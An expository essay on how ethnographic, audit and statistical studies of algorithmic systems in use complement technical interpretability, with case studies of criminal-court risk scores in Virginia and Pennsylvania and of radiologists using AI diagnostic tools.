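# Social-science studies of algorithmic systems in use, and what they add to technical interpretability

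## Two ways to study an algorithmic system

An algorithmic system is a model or a set of rules together with the people, data, interfaces and organisations through which it has effects. The system behind a social media feed, for example, includes the ranking that orders posts, the users who post, the engineers who adjust the ranking and the company that sells advertisements beside it. Researchers study these systems in two main ways. Social scientists watch and interview the people who build, use, adapt to and exploit them. They also test the systems' outputs from outside and run experiments on users in their ordinary lives. Researchers in technical interpretability, a branch of computer science, study the model itself. They explain its outputs by its internal computations or by the parts of the input that led to them.

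Computer scientists and social scientists often mean different things by "algorithm". Introductory computer science defines it as a recipe, a sequence of well-defined operations. In a 2018 interview, the anthropologist Nick Seaver started from a much looser definition, that an algorithm is whatever someone says it is (*Nick Seaver on Dissecting the Algorithmic Organism*, Social Science Space). He thought both definitions useful. The recipe definition lets a computer scientist work out how efficiently a procedure will run on given data, but it leaves out the engineering team that chose the procedure or implemented it incorrectly. Social scientists who want to include those people call their work sociotechnical, meaning that they study the technical and social parts of a system as one object. Data & Society's *How to Think Like a Sociotechnical Researcher*, adapted from a 2024 talk at that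 research institute, starts from the premise that no system is purely technical and that technology and society shape each other.

### From factories to black boxes

Social scientists wrote about machinery long before they wrote about algorithms. Nelson (2026), in *Field Theory*, discusses two whose arguments did not depend on examining how the machines worked internally. Max Weber saw in the factory system a drive to organise life by calculation and control, and W. E. B. Du Bois documented in 1902 how automation displaced Black craftspeople.

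Sociologists, anthropologists and communication scholars who turned to software in the 2010s often could not see what they wanted to study. To explain why, Christin's *The ethnographer and the algorithm* (2020) draws on three kinds of opacity distinguished in Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the machine "thinks"*. The first is secrecy, because companies and administrations guard code and data as valuable property. The second is technical illiteracy, because most people cannot read code even when its owner publishes it. The third comes from machine learning, in which a computer builds its own representation of a classification from data "without regard for human comprehension", in Burrell's words. A trained programmer can read every line of such a system and still not know how it reached a decision. Christin adds size as a further obstacle. Google's services ran on more than two billion lines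 of code according to a 2015 count, and at that scale even the programmers may be unable to find the part responsible for a given outcome.

These kinds of opacity have different remedies. Publication ends secrecy and teaching reduces illiteracy, but neither does much to explain a model whose internal representations no human wrote, which is what interpretability research tries to do. Nelson puts more weight on the owners. She argues that opacity results largely from commercial decisions, because companies deploy systems they do not fully understand and profit from the difficulty of questioning them. If she is right, some apparent technical limits are choices that a company or a regulator could reverse.

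### Audits, and an objection to them

In this literature, a black box is a device that observers can understand only through its inputs and outputs. Some investigators developed a method that relies on these alone. The Tow Center's *Reverse Engineering*, a guide for journalists, points out that the input and output are two little openings in the box. An investigator who varies the inputs enough and watches the outputs closely can piece together a theory of how the system works without seeing its code.

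Algorithm audits grew out of older studies of discrimination, in which researchers sent employers applications from fictitious job seekers. One of Christin's examples is the 2018 audit of facial analysis by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru. They built a new, more diverse set of faces, ran three commercial programs on it, and found that the programs misclassified darker-skinned women at a significantly higher rate than any other group.

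In *Algorithms as culture* (2017), the anthropologist Seaver objected to this way of working and asked critical researchers to treat algorithms as "multiples", unstable objects that people create through their varied practices with them. An algorithm "as" culture consists of human practices, whereas an algorithm "in" culture would be a separate technical thing that acts on music or news from outside. Facebook's feed, for example, works as it does this week because of many human decisions, and it will work differently next week because people choose to change it. From this standpoint, an auditor who treats an algorithm's inside as unknowable takes part in "enacting an understanding of the algorithm as a black box".

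Seaver argues that audits, like the efforts to hide how a system operates, are among the practices that make algorithms secret and keep them so. He does not hold auditors responsible for the secrecy, since they are responding to other people's efforts to hide the system, a qualification quoted in Carrigan (2019), *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*. His argument is about framing and would be hard to test. It does not invalidate the findings of a good audit, such as Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates, which long conversations with engineers would not have produced. But it does point out that input-output tests don't show why a team built a system as it did or how people go on changing it.

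Seaver's alternative came from his fieldwork among people who build music recommender systems. He sat in meetings, watched conference presentations and interviewed people in different positions. He liked to ask engineers to explain basic techniques he already understood, because people use comparisons when they teach. They likened their work to gardening, plumbing, architecture and policing, and in his view each comparison implies different choices about the software. Where companies kept him out, he "scavenged" information from mailing lists, patent applications, hackathons, press releases and off-the-record chats. Carrigan also notes Seaver's warning against treating a company as a single speaker, since nothing intrinsic binds an engineering team to a social media intern or a founder. In a later commentary, *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?*, Seaver recalls Conway's Law, programmers'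 lore from the late 1960s which holds that software takes the shape of the organisation that makes it. If so, an ethnographer who studies the organisation also learns about the software.

### Christin's three strategies

According to Christin, ethnographers have studied algorithms from two sides. Some study construction, focusing on the engineers, managers and hidden pieceworkers who make a system run. Others study reception and find, for instance, that drivers and care workers on gig platforms resent how hard it is to understand the way software assigns tasks. Users also form folk theories, which are informal beliefs about how a system works that guide how they use it.

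Christin argues that ethnographers can study only the places they can enter, and that every kind of opacity keeps them out. She proposes following the relations among software, people and institutions instead of trying to see inside the software. She takes the idea from the sociologist Michel Callon, who described how marine biologists, fishermen and scallops in a French bay entered a working alliance in the 1970s that later collapsed. Her article develops this idea into three strategies.

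Refraction, a term from optics, means watching what changes when a system enters an existing social setting. Christin compared newsrooms in the United States and France that used analytics software, which gives editors live figures on page views, reading time and sources of traffic. Journalists in some organisations dismissed the figures as "vanity metrics" and a sign of market pressure, while those in others welcomed them as democratic feedback from readers. Newsrooms used similar software very differently, depending on how they divided their labour, what standing they had among their peers and how their journalists pictured their audience.

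Comparison means studying two settings side by side to find what is particular to each tool. With Sarah Brayne, Christin compared predictive software in police departments with risk scores in criminal courts. Staff in both places feared closer surveillance by managers and the loss of their skills. Legal professionals often found their tools mysterious, but the police did not find theirs especially opaque. Police departments, which are more hierarchical than courts, also applied their software more strictly. Because the tools differ as well as the organisations, the comparison cannot show how much of the contrast comes from each.

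In triangulation, researchers use the algorithm itself as a research tool. Christin and Rebecca Lewis studied YouTube "drama" channels, which cover feuds among the site's celebrities. To find people to interview, they contacted every relevant creator whom YouTube, Twitter and Instagram recommended to them. They also learned about their own position through the platforms, when creators comparing notes on the interviews in private messages accidentally sent some of those messages to them. One participant secretly recorded an interview and asked to post it, which the researchers later interpreted as an attempt to distract from a racism scandal. Because a sample recruited this way depends on the platforms' rankings, it can easily miss creators whom the platforms seldom recommend.

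Christin concedes that access to technology companies is still hard to get. She also concedes that her approach fits least well where automated systems interact mainly with each other, as in high-frequency trading. She notes that even there, ethnographers find people who design, maintain and repair them.

### The methods in brief

Ethnography is one of several methods in the study of use, and each yields a different kind of evidence.

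- Ethnography is long first-hand observation of people in their own setting, usually combined with interviews. It captures what people do as well as what they report, in a small number of places and through the eyes of a particular observer.
- An interview study collects people's own accounts of how they use a system and how they think it works. Such accounts are good evidence about belief and much weaker evidence about the system.
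- An algorithm audit is a systematic test of a system's outputs, often without the owner's help. It can measure errors and disparities for the inputs that the auditors chose to try.
- A test account is an automated account that behaves by a script so that researchers can record what a platform shows it. Control over the script makes causes easier to isolate, though real people may behave quite differently.
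- In data donation, people give researchers the records that a platform holds on them. The records describe real use, by the kind of person who volunteers.
- A field experiment assigns real users at random to different versions of a system in their ordinary lives. Chance makes the groups alike on average, so a later difference between them beyond what chance would produce is evidence of what the version did.
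- A usage-log study counts and classifies the records that a system keeps as people use it. It can cover very large numbers of people, but the company usually controls the records, and they seldom reveal what anyone did afterwards.

### What technical interpretability does

Most models that interpretability researchers study are neural networks. A neural network has many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers that pass numbers forward. Training adjusts the strengths of the connections between neurons, called weights, until the outputs are good. The numbers the neurons produce for a particular input are called activations. Anyone with the model's files can read all of these numbers, but it is hard to say what they mean. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases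 do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

Some researchers avoid the problem by building models simple enough to read, such as decision trees. Others ask why a finished model made one particular decision, usually with feature attribution, which scores each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. The result might be a coloured patch over the region of a medical scan that contributed most, or a list of factors in a loan application with income and existing debts at the top. LIME and SHAP, two widely used attribution methods, can both work by varying the input and recording how the output changes, so they resemble an audit of a single decision. Many explanation tools, the software that shows a user or engineer why a model gave an output, are based on attribution.

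Mechanistic interpretability is the search for the internal parts of a network that cause its behaviour. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) define it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that humans can understand. Like others in the field, they compare the work to reverse-engineering a compiled program.

A probe is one of the simpler tools of technical interpretability. Researchers run many inputs through a model, save the activations at some layer, and train a small separate classifier to predict a property of the input, such as whether a word is a noun, from those activations alone. If the classifier does well on new inputs, the layer carries information about that property. But the model may not use that information, which is why Sharkey and colleagues warn that probes detect correlations rather than causes.

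In attribution, a feature is a part of the input, but in mechanistic work it is a property that the network represents internally, which researchers formally define as a direction in the space of activations. One well-known feature in an image model responds to curves. Ideally each neuron would represent one feature, but real neurons commonly respond to several unrelated things, a problem called polysemanticity. A circuit is a set of features and the weights that link them. If the network is a graph with neurons *V* and connections *E*, a circuit is a smaller graph, made of some of these neurons and connections, that carries out one identifiable task.

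To test whether a part causes an output, researchers intervene on it. The standard technique, activation patching, takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model receives a normal input and answers correctly, and the researchers save its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, it receives an altered input that spoils the answer.
3. In the patched run, it receives the altered input again, but the researchers replace the activations of one component with the saved ones.

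Suppose the model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.7 in the patched run. Patching the component has restored (0.7 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1), or 75%, of the probability lost to the corruption, so the component is a good candidate for the circuit. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report a dispute over how much such a result proves, since a change in the output does not by itself establish what the component does in normal operation.

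The method has had clear successes on small models. Sharkey and colleagues recall a small network that learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face. A person would carry and wrap around, but the network's solution was based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves. Researchers recognised this strategy only after studying the network's internals. The method has been less successful on large models. In January 2025, Sharkey and more than two dozen co-authors, some of them at Anthropic and Google DeepMind, judged that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" before it met most of its goals. They noted that neither single neurons nor whole layers are satisfactory units of analysis.

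Mechanistic interpretability was also a small field. When Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science database in the spring of 2025, they found 1,963 publications from 2024 under "explainable artificial intelligence" and 23 under "mechanistic interpretability", up from 3 in 2022. The real difference is smaller, because much mechanistic work appears on blogs and forums that the database does not cover.

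### A notation for the whole system

A little notation helps to keep track of which part of a system a finding concerns. Let *m* stand for the model, *x* for its input and *y* for its output:

*y = m(x)*

People often choose *x* in the light of what they believe about *m*, and the belief may be wrong. Where they change their behaviour or data to get a better result, in a way the owner did not intend, they are gaming the system. Someone then turns the output into a decision *d*:

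*d = h(y, circumstances)*

Here *h* is the usually unwritten rule that a judge, an editor or an ordinary user follows when acting on an output. Discretion is the freedom to depart from the recommendation in *y*. The decision slightly changes the world, which changes later inputs.

In Christin's newsrooms, *x* is the record of what readers click, *m* is the analytics software, *y* is the traffic figure on the editor's screen, and *d* is the editor's decision to move a story up the homepage. The new position brings the story more clicks, which enter the next *x*. If two editors see the same *y* and decide differently, they have a different *h* or face different circumstances, so the difference is not due to *m*.

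Seaver's interview describes a case where the feedback also reaches the model. A user of a dating site has a mistaken theory about how it matches people and behaves accordingly. The engineers have to allow for that behaviour when they next work on the system, so the false belief about *m* changes *x* and then *m*.

Interpretability research explains *m*, while the study of use explains the choice of *x*, the rule *h* and the feedback. The notation only labels these parts and yields no predictions. It also separates *m* from everything around it, which Seaver would reject, because he finds no concrete place to point to as the real algorithm. This separation is easier to make for some systems than for others. A judge receives a risk score once and acts on it, whereas in a conversation with a chatbot each *y* becomes part of the next *x* within seconds.

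## Risk scores in criminal courts

American courts use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial and whom to imprison after conviction. The scores are computed from a defendant's age, criminal record and similar facts, and rank defendants by how likely they are to reoffend. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reports that courts used such scores at sentencing in 28 states, and in some counties of at least seven more. A few of the tools belong to private companies that keep them secret. Most are public and so simple that a reader can understand the whole model in a few minutes, which makes them a useful first case for asking what is left to find out once a model is understood.

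### A model that fits on one page

Virginia's Nonviolent Risk Assessment applies to people convicted of drug, larceny or fraud offences who have no violent conviction and would otherwise go to jail or prison. To build it, the state's Sentencing Commission studied 1,500 nonviolent offenders and assigned points to the facts that predicted a new felony conviction within three years. A probation officer or prosecutor adds up a defendant's points on a worksheet and, if the total is below a cut-off, ticks the "Recommended for Alternative Punishment" box on the cover sheet. This recommendation, called diversion, usually means probation or another sanction outside jail, though for someone facing prison it can mean a shorter jail term.

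The table below scores two invented defendants. Its items follow a list in a slide presentation by Kern, a director of the Commission. The two point values marked with an asterisk are Virginia's. The other values and the cut-off of 30 are made up to show the arithmetic.

| Item | Points | Man aged 22 | Man aged 45 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 13* | 13 | 0 |
| Male | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Not regularly employed | 6 | 6 | 6 |
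| Current offence is larceny | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Never married by age 26 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Additional offences | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrest in the past 18 months | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Earlier felony record | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Five or more earlier adult incarcerations | 9* | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 31 | 18 |

Both men stole something, neither has a steady job and neither has a record. The older man falls below the cut-off and gets the recommendation, while the younger man misses it because of his age. As a formula, the score is

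*score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉*

where each *x* is 1 if the item applies and 0 if it does not, and each *w* is the number of points. In the notation introduced earlier, this sum and the cut-off make up the whole of *m*, and the output *y* is a ticked or empty box.

The form shows that being under 30 adds more points than five or more earlier incarcerations do. A reader who also knew that judges have long treated youth as a reason for mercy could have guessed where judges and the score would disagree. But the form doesn't show how often they would disagree, or how this would affect crime and imprisonment.

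### What Virginia wanted from it

In 1994 Virginia abolished parole and lengthened sentences for violent crime. Legislators wanted to imprison fewer nonviolent offenders to free prison beds. The Virginia Code (2014) directs the Virginia Criminal Sentencing Commission to develop a risk tool and to study whether the state could place 25% of such offenders in alternative sanctions. The Commission began a pilot in 1997 and introduced a revised form statewide in July 2002, according to its *2025 Annual Report* (2025).

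Virginia's sentencing guidelines are voluntary, but a judge who goes outside the recommended range must give a written reason. The risk score widened that range for low-risk defendants by adding diversion to it, so judges comply with the guidelines whether they follow the recommendation to divert or ignore it and impose the usual jail term. The overall compliance rate, 81.4% of 17,866 cases in the 2025 fiscal year, is therefore weak evidence of whether judges use the score.

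In the state's 2016 sentencing records, 46% of all offenders who qualified for the assessment scored as low risk, which meant they were recommended for an alternative to jail or prison. Courts gave 42% of this group an alternative sentence. So out of every 100 eligible offenders, courts diverted about 19 (0.46 × 0.42 = 0.193) and sent another 27 to jail or prison despite the recommendation.

Judges also divert some people whom the score does not recommend for diversion. Stevenson and Doleac put the diversion rate for this group at 16% in an earlier period. If that rate still held in 2016, it would add about 9 diversions per 100 eligible people, roughly half the number that followed a recommendation.

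### How the effect was measured

These percentages do not show whether the score changed anything, since judges might have diverted the same people without it. Stevenson and Doleac dealt with this problem in two ways, using the Commission's records of felony sentences since 1995, which they matched to court records to add race and new charges. The figures below are from their longer 2019 working paper and may differ somewhat from those in the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024), which reaches the same main conclusions.

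Their first method, regression discontinuity, uses the cut-off. A person who scores one point below it is much like a person who scores one point above, except that one has a ticked box and the other does not. If sentences jump at the cut-off, the box is the likely cause. In simplified form, they estimated

*sentence = a + b·score + c·above + d·(score × above) + controls*

where *above* is 1 for people over the cut-off and 0 for everyone else. The terms *b* and *d* allow sentences to rise gradually with the score on either side, and *c* measures the jump. Defendants just above the cut-off were 6 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than those just below, and their sentences were about 23% longer. Age, race, criminal record and offence did not jump at the same point. So the score did influence sentences, at least near the cut-off.

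The second method, difference-in-differences, compares how two groups change over time. Suppose incarceration fell from 80% to 77% among people eligible for the score, and from 81% to 80% among people who were not. The estimated effect would be −3 − (−1) = −2 percentage points, assuming the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the score. Stevenson and Doleac found no sign that the groups were already diverging in the several years before the reform.

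By this measure the reform missed both of its aims. Neither the chance of incarceration nor the average sentence length changed detectably for nonviolent offenders. The rate of new felony convictions within three years rose by about one percentage point in the main analysis. Most other definitions of reoffending showed no clear change, though a few suggested a small fall in new charges after five to seven years. Overall, the results do not clearly show that public safety improved.

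The tool could only recommend leniency, yet it did not change the overall level of incarceration. After 2002, sentences fell by roughly 7% for the fifth of defendants with the lowest predicted scores and rose by about 10% for the fifth with the highest, so severity towards one group offset leniency towards the other. Judges apparently treated the absence of a recommendation as information too.

Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the top of the recommended sentence, yet after its adoption people convicted of rape were 5 percentage points less likely to be incarcerated and received sentences about 24% shorter. Several judges offered Stevenson and Doleac an explanation. A judge who releases someone who then commits a serious crime may face public anger, and can cite a low score to justify the release. The researchers call this the "Willie Horton hypothesis", after an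 offender who featured in political attack advertisements in the 1980s. It remains a hypothesis, and sex offences made up only 3% of their sample. But it is consistent with the economist Albright's conclusion, from a study of bail recommendations, that algorithms can change decisions by shifting incentives as well as by supplying predictions. On this account, judges may use a score to defend a decision they already wanted to make.

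### Mercy for the young

Stevenson and Doleac compared defendants with the same risk score and guideline sentence to learn why judges departed from the score. Judges were 6 to 7 percentage points more likely to divert defendants under 23 than older ones, both among people with a ticked box, 44% of whom were diverted overall, and among people without one. Judges were also somewhat more lenient towards women and the unemployed.

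Stevenson and Doleac tested whether judges departed from the score because they had noticed signs of risk that the form missed. They built their own score with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages the predictions of many decision trees and can pick up combinations of facts that a simple sum ignores. The judges' departures did not line up with this second score, as they should have if judges were correcting the form's errors. The researchers concluded that judges were probably pursuing a different goal, since many people consider the young less blameworthy and more easily harmed by prison.

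Judges used their discretion to divert higher-risk Black defendants about 3 percentage points less often than white defendants with similar scores and guideline sentences. Statewide, the researchers found no evidence that the tool widened racial gaps, though they could not rule out a moderate increase in sentence length. In the half of courts that seemed to respond most to the score, sentences for Black defendants rose by about 17% relative to those for white defendants. The researchers treat this figure as a warning sign because the measure of responsiveness is noisy and those judges may differ in other ways. Albright found a similar pattern in bail decisions, where lenient recommendations increased the gap between Black and white defendants with identical scores.

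What if judges had simply obeyed? Stevenson and Doleac simulated this in three steps.

1. They gave everyone below the cut-off a sentence without incarceration.
2. They gave everyone above it the sentence typical for that risk score and guideline recommendation, ignoring all other characteristics.
3. They left the sentences of people without a score as they were, and then repeated the before-and-after comparison.

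In a simulation of full compliance, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants, and their relative sentence length rose by about half. The actual increases after 2002 were 4 points and about 12%, so judges shielded young people from most of the effect. The simulation also produced a relative increase of 3.7 points in incarceration for Black defendants, which shrank and lost statistical significance when the researchers replaced some of the non-jail sentences with short jail terms. Stevenson and Doleac report in the 2024 article that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

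Leniency towards a high-risk group limits how much crime a score can prevent. Stevenson and Doleac's evidence suggests that prison did not cancel out the gains by making people more likely to offend later. People just above the cut-off were 8 percentage points less likely than those just below to face a new felony charge within three years, presumably in part because more of them were locked up. Leniency therefore allows some crimes that incarceration would have prevented. Judges may still have had a reason for it, but that doesn't establish that they struck the right balance.

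### Judges who never looked

Virginia's records show patterns in what judges did but contain little about what they were thinking, so researchers have to ask them. For *Ghosting the Machine*, Pruss (2023) interviewed 23 people in Pennsylvania, including 15 criminal court judges, about a sentencing score that the state introduced in July 2020. This score is also a short sum of points, with totals from 0 to 18. Defendants under 21 get 5 points for age, and those over 49 get none.

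Almost all of the judges ignored the tool. Only two said that they consulted it regularly, and neither could recall it ever affecting a decision. Some judges did not know where to find the recommendation on the form they received at every sentencing. One judge, unable to believe that the county had such a tool, telephoned a supervising judge during the interview.

After years of criticism, much of it about racial bias, Pennsylvania's sentencing commission removed the most controversial parts of its risk assessment tool. The final version showed judges a small box instead of a score or risk category. The box read "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. "Additional Information" was a suggestion that the judge order a pre-sentence report on the defendant's background. But judges already had firm habits about these reports. Some ordered them after every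 trial, others almost never did, and nearly half found the contents unhelpful. A report can also take 60 days or more, and the defendant may spend that time in jail.

Training also failed. The commission had planned a six-month training campaign, but its staff told Pruss that the pandemic had derailed it. One judge had an online training session running in the background during the interview with Pruss.

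Pruss attributes the judges' resistance more to how the organisations around them had designed and publicised the tool than to their feelings about algorithms. Researchers often attribute such resistance to distrust of algorithms, or to the fears of surveillance and lost skills that Christin found among court staff. Pruss heard similar feelings, and one judge spoke of being "elected to be a judge, not a robot". But this tool did not monitor anyone, and most judges in her study wanted more data at sentencing. Of the four who were enthusiastic about risk assessment, only one regularly looked at this tool.

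Pruss's sample was small, as only 17% of the 86 judges she approached agreed to take part. She also discloses her involvement in campaigns against this sort of technology. But judges who agree to discuss a risk score probably know more about it than their colleagues, so the sample is more likely to overstate use than to understate it. The commission's own figures are also consistent with her findings, since the rate at which judges ordered reports did not change after the tool was introduced.

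### The people who fill in the form

A score also depends on whoever enters the facts. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, studied this earlier stage through interviews with 74 people, mostly staff of agencies that assess defendants before trial. She first interviewed 26 supervisors and data analysts across 11 states, then 48 people in Virginia, and visited eight jurisdictions. Virginia's pretrial score, like its separate sentencing score, is a sum of points.

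Pretrial officers collect part of the information by interviewing defendants in jail, and correctional staff have to arrange the interviews. Officers in one jurisdiction suspected that jail staff were falsely reporting that defendants had declined, to avoid arranging the interviews. A missing score can harm the defendant. A public defender told Riley that courts use a note in the file against defendants when it describes them as uncooperative.

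Even an item that seems factual leaves room for judgement. Under Virginia's rules, a person counts as employed if they work 20 hours a week or are the main carer for a child or another relative. One officer told Riley that he did not care whether the work was on the books. He thought the real question was whether the defendant's time had some structure. Other officers might reasonably insist on proof. If the 22-year-old in the table works 20 hours a week for cash, he will get 25 points from an officer who counts the job and 31 from one who does not, and the cut-off lies between those scores.

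Riley calls such interventions overrides and distinguishes two kinds. In a formal override, an officer accepts the score but recommends something else, citing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in writing. An auditor could count these from the written record. In an informal override, the officer adjusts what goes into the score, or how the result reaches the court, because the likely recommendation seems wrong. The form on file may then show no inconsistency. In the notation, a formal override belongs to *h*, the rule for acting on an output, while an informal one can change *x* before the model runs.

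### How interviews and statistics correct each other

Riley's findings raise a problem for the statistical work. Regression discontinuity assumes that nobody adjusts scores to move people across the cut-off. If Virginia's officers had lowered scores to get sympathetic defendants under it, those just below would differ from those just above in ways the data might not capture. Stevenson and Doleac checked for this and found no obvious pile-up of scores on either side and no jump in defendants' characteristics, although the scores are lumpy, which makes the first check harder to interpret. These results are reassuring about deliberate manipulation at the cut-off, but they do not rule out the subtler judgement Riley describes, since an officer who reads the employment rule generously for everyone will shift scores without producing a pile-up.

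Sentencing records provide a check on what judges say about their own decisions. In a statewide survey that Stevenson and Doleac cite, half of Virginia's judges said they always or almost always considered the nonviolent risk score, while one sceptic remarked, "I also don't go to psychics." The sentencing data suggest that considering a score often changed little. The jump at the cut-off was largest in the first two years, had shrunk by 2005, and was statistically indistinguishable from zero in most later periods. The share of low-risk defendants who were diverted eventually fell from 45–50% to 35–40%. Interviews would probably not have revealed that judges were less lenient towards Black defendants with the same high scores, because judges may be unaware of this or unwilling to admit it.

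Interviews can also help show who or what shaped a sentence. The Virginia records contain one final sentence per case, and Stevenson and Doleac write of "judges" for convenience. But most felony convictions come from guilty pleas, and prosecutors often negotiate the sentence beforehand. The Commission's staff told Stevenson and Doleac that officials were less likely to complete a risk form when a plea agreement had fixed the sentence. Prosecutors therefore exercise some of what looks like judicial discretion in the data. Stevenson and Doleac also mention research suggesting that judges divert more low-risk people in counties where an alternative such as mental health treatment is available.

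### Would a better model or a stricter rule help?

Virginia's tool may have been too crude and its rules too permissive, and a modern model or a binding recommendation might have worked. Some support comes from an influential 2018 simulation, cited by Stevenson and Doleac, in which an algorithm that decided pretrial detention by itself could have cut crime by up to 24% without adding to the jail population. However, the simulation did not test a tool that only advises judges, like Virginia's.

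The argument for a better model is the weaker part of the objection. Stevenson and Doleac compared Virginia's checklist with their random forest among defendants who were borderline for a prison sentence. They split these defendants into thirds by each score and estimated how many in each third would be charged with a new felony within a year if left free.

| Third of defendants | Virginia's checklist | Random forest |
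|---|---|---|
| Lowest scores | 14% | 13% |
| Middle scores | 23% | 21% |
| Highest scores | 27% | 27% |

The checklist and the random forest perform practically the same. Both separate lower-risk from higher-risk people but leave most of the outcome unexplained. Even in favourable conditions, the scores accounted for less than 3% of the variation in who reoffended. Because the random forest used largely the same kinds of facts as the checklist, the comparison is strong evidence that a more complex formula would not help much, but weaker evidence that richer data would not. A more accurate model would probably still weight youth heavily, because young people reoffend more, and judges would still have their reasons for leniency towards them.

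Better predictions can also fail to improve decisions. *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (Green and Chen, 2020) reports an experiment with 2,140 lay participants. Seeing a risk score changed how much weight people gave to risk relative to other considerations, and this offset the gains in accuracy. Judges have training and experience that these participants lacked, so the effect may differ in size in a courtroom.

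In the 2016 figures, a rule binding judges to the score's recommendation would have kept another 27 of every 100 eligible people out of jail or prison, or shortened their time there, which is close to what Virginia's legislators had wanted. It would also have taken away the discretion that protected defendants under 23. Legislators could remove age from the form, but they would lose one of its best predictors. Or they could bind judges only when the score recommends diversion. That might avoid some of the harm to the young, but Virginia's judges became harsher when the diversion box was left empty, and this rule would not prevent that.

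Stricter rules would also put more pressure on the people who fill in the form. If the total determined the sentence, the sentence could depend on what an officer counts as a job, and a prosecutor could complete the worksheet while bargaining over the plea. Riley's interviews suggest that some staff already adjust entries when a recommendation conflicts with their sense of duty. Discretion might then move from judges in open court to staff in offices, where few people would see it. Researchers could test for this after such a reform by checking whether scores cluster at the cut-off. Stevenson and Doleac did not find such clustering when the recommendation was only advice.

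## Explanations in the hands of clinicians and engineers

A judge can add up the points on Virginia's form to see why it left the diversion box empty, but a doctor who uses a neural network to read scans has no such worksheet. Engineers build explanation tools to show doctors why a model gave an answer, and hope this will help them know when to reject it. Whether it does depends on how doctors read the explanation, how much time they have and what else they can consult, so researchers need to study how doctors use the explanation tools as well as the models.

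Such a tool can succeed or fail in two separate ways. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what the model did. It is useful if people who see it make better decisions than they would have made without it. Adding the explanation *e* to the earlier notation gives

*d = h(y, e, circumstances)*

A computer scientist can test whether an explanation *e* is faithful to the model *m* without involving any users, but testing whether it is useful requires people, because usefulness appears only in the decision *d*.

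### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied how doctors use AI tools that don't explain their results. Over ten months from January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours watching 40 radiologists in three departments of a large American teaching hospital, took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses and conducted 33 interviews. Each department had a tool based on neural networks, with good published results. The radiologists formed their own opinion before looking at the tool's result, and in all three departments the two disagreed in most of the cases the researchers observed.

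| | Chest | Breast | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Find lung nodules and judge whether they are cancerous | Find abnormal tissue and judge whether it is cancerous | Judge the maturity of a child's bones |
| Main evidence | CT scans in thin slices | Mammograms | One X-ray of the hand and wrist |
| Tool's output | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes around suspicious spots | A bone age in years and months |
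| Doubt before seeing the output | High | High | Low |
| Usual response to disagreement | Examined the spot again and often revised the diagnosis | Glanced at the spot and dismissed the result | Looked at the same X-ray again and kept their own answer |

When the tool circled something unexpected, the chest radiologists investigated by zooming in, scrolling through the neighbouring slices, changing the contrast and comparing older scans. One doctor found three circles in places he had not flagged. After examining each, he rejected one and added the other two to his diagnosis. When the results failed to load one afternoon, a colleague messaged the technician, then telephoned, and only reluctantly wrote her report without them. Lebovitz and colleagues call the radiologists' checks on the circles "AI interrogation practices". The checks gave the radiologists independent grounds for accepting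 or rejecting a circle, although they never learned why the tool had drawn it.

Breast radiologists evaluated over 100 patients on a typical day, at less than three minutes each. Their tool often marked spots they had already judged normal, and one doctor described "blowing off" many of its results. They also did not feel able to cancel a biopsy just because the tool had not marked the spot that worried them.

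The pediatric radiologists had welcomed their bone-age tool, since matching an X-ray to a textbook picture seemed ideal for a computer. But the textbook has one picture for each year of age, while the tool gave answers such as 11 years 8 months, and the doctors could not see how anyone would justify the months. In one case, a radiologist put a boy's bone age at eight or nine and the tool put it close to ten. She checked the X-ray against the textbook again, found nothing new and kept her answer. Published tests had found that the tool agreed with specialists in over 95% of cases, but they measured agreement on whether a child's bone age was normal, and two readers can agree on that while differing about the age itself.

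### Why only one department took the tool in

Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that the difference depended on whether the tool could reduce the doctors' uncertainty, how much time they had, and how rich their other evidence was. A CT scan, for example, offers many more ways to check a disputed spot than a single X-ray of a hand. Attitudes and seniority do not explain the difference, since radiologists in all three departments were positive about adopting AI, and senior and junior doctors used the tools in similar ways.

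The kind of doubt radiologists faced probably mattered too. Chest radiologists worried most about missing a nodule among hundreds of similar white circles, and a tool that pointed to candidates helped them find it. They had fairly explicit criteria for judging a nodule once they found it, such as whether it was larger than five millimetres. Breast radiologists agonised more over whether a spot was malignant, and a mark on the image gave them no new grounds for deciding.

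The three departments differ in disease, equipment, workload and software, so the study cannot show how much each factor contributed. The researchers saw the chest radiologists become more confident, but without long-term results for the patients they could not tell whether diagnoses improved. They also do not establish how regular use affects a doctor's skill, and they warn that doctors who routinely endorse a tool's results may come to reproduce its errors.

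Published work on the bone-age tool's algorithm described explanations in the form of maps showing which areas of the X-ray most affected the result, but the hospital had not installed them. Two of the radiologists had debated whether the tool was using the wrist bones, which they considered less reliable, and such a map might have settled the question. The hospital's leader of AI research thought explanations unnecessary as long as users could see that a tool performed well. The radiologists' frustration counts against this view. But the chest department made good use of a tool without explanations, and the breast radiologists had only three minutes per patient, which a map would not have changed. Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that explanations may enable doctors to engage with a tool but cannot guarantee that they will.

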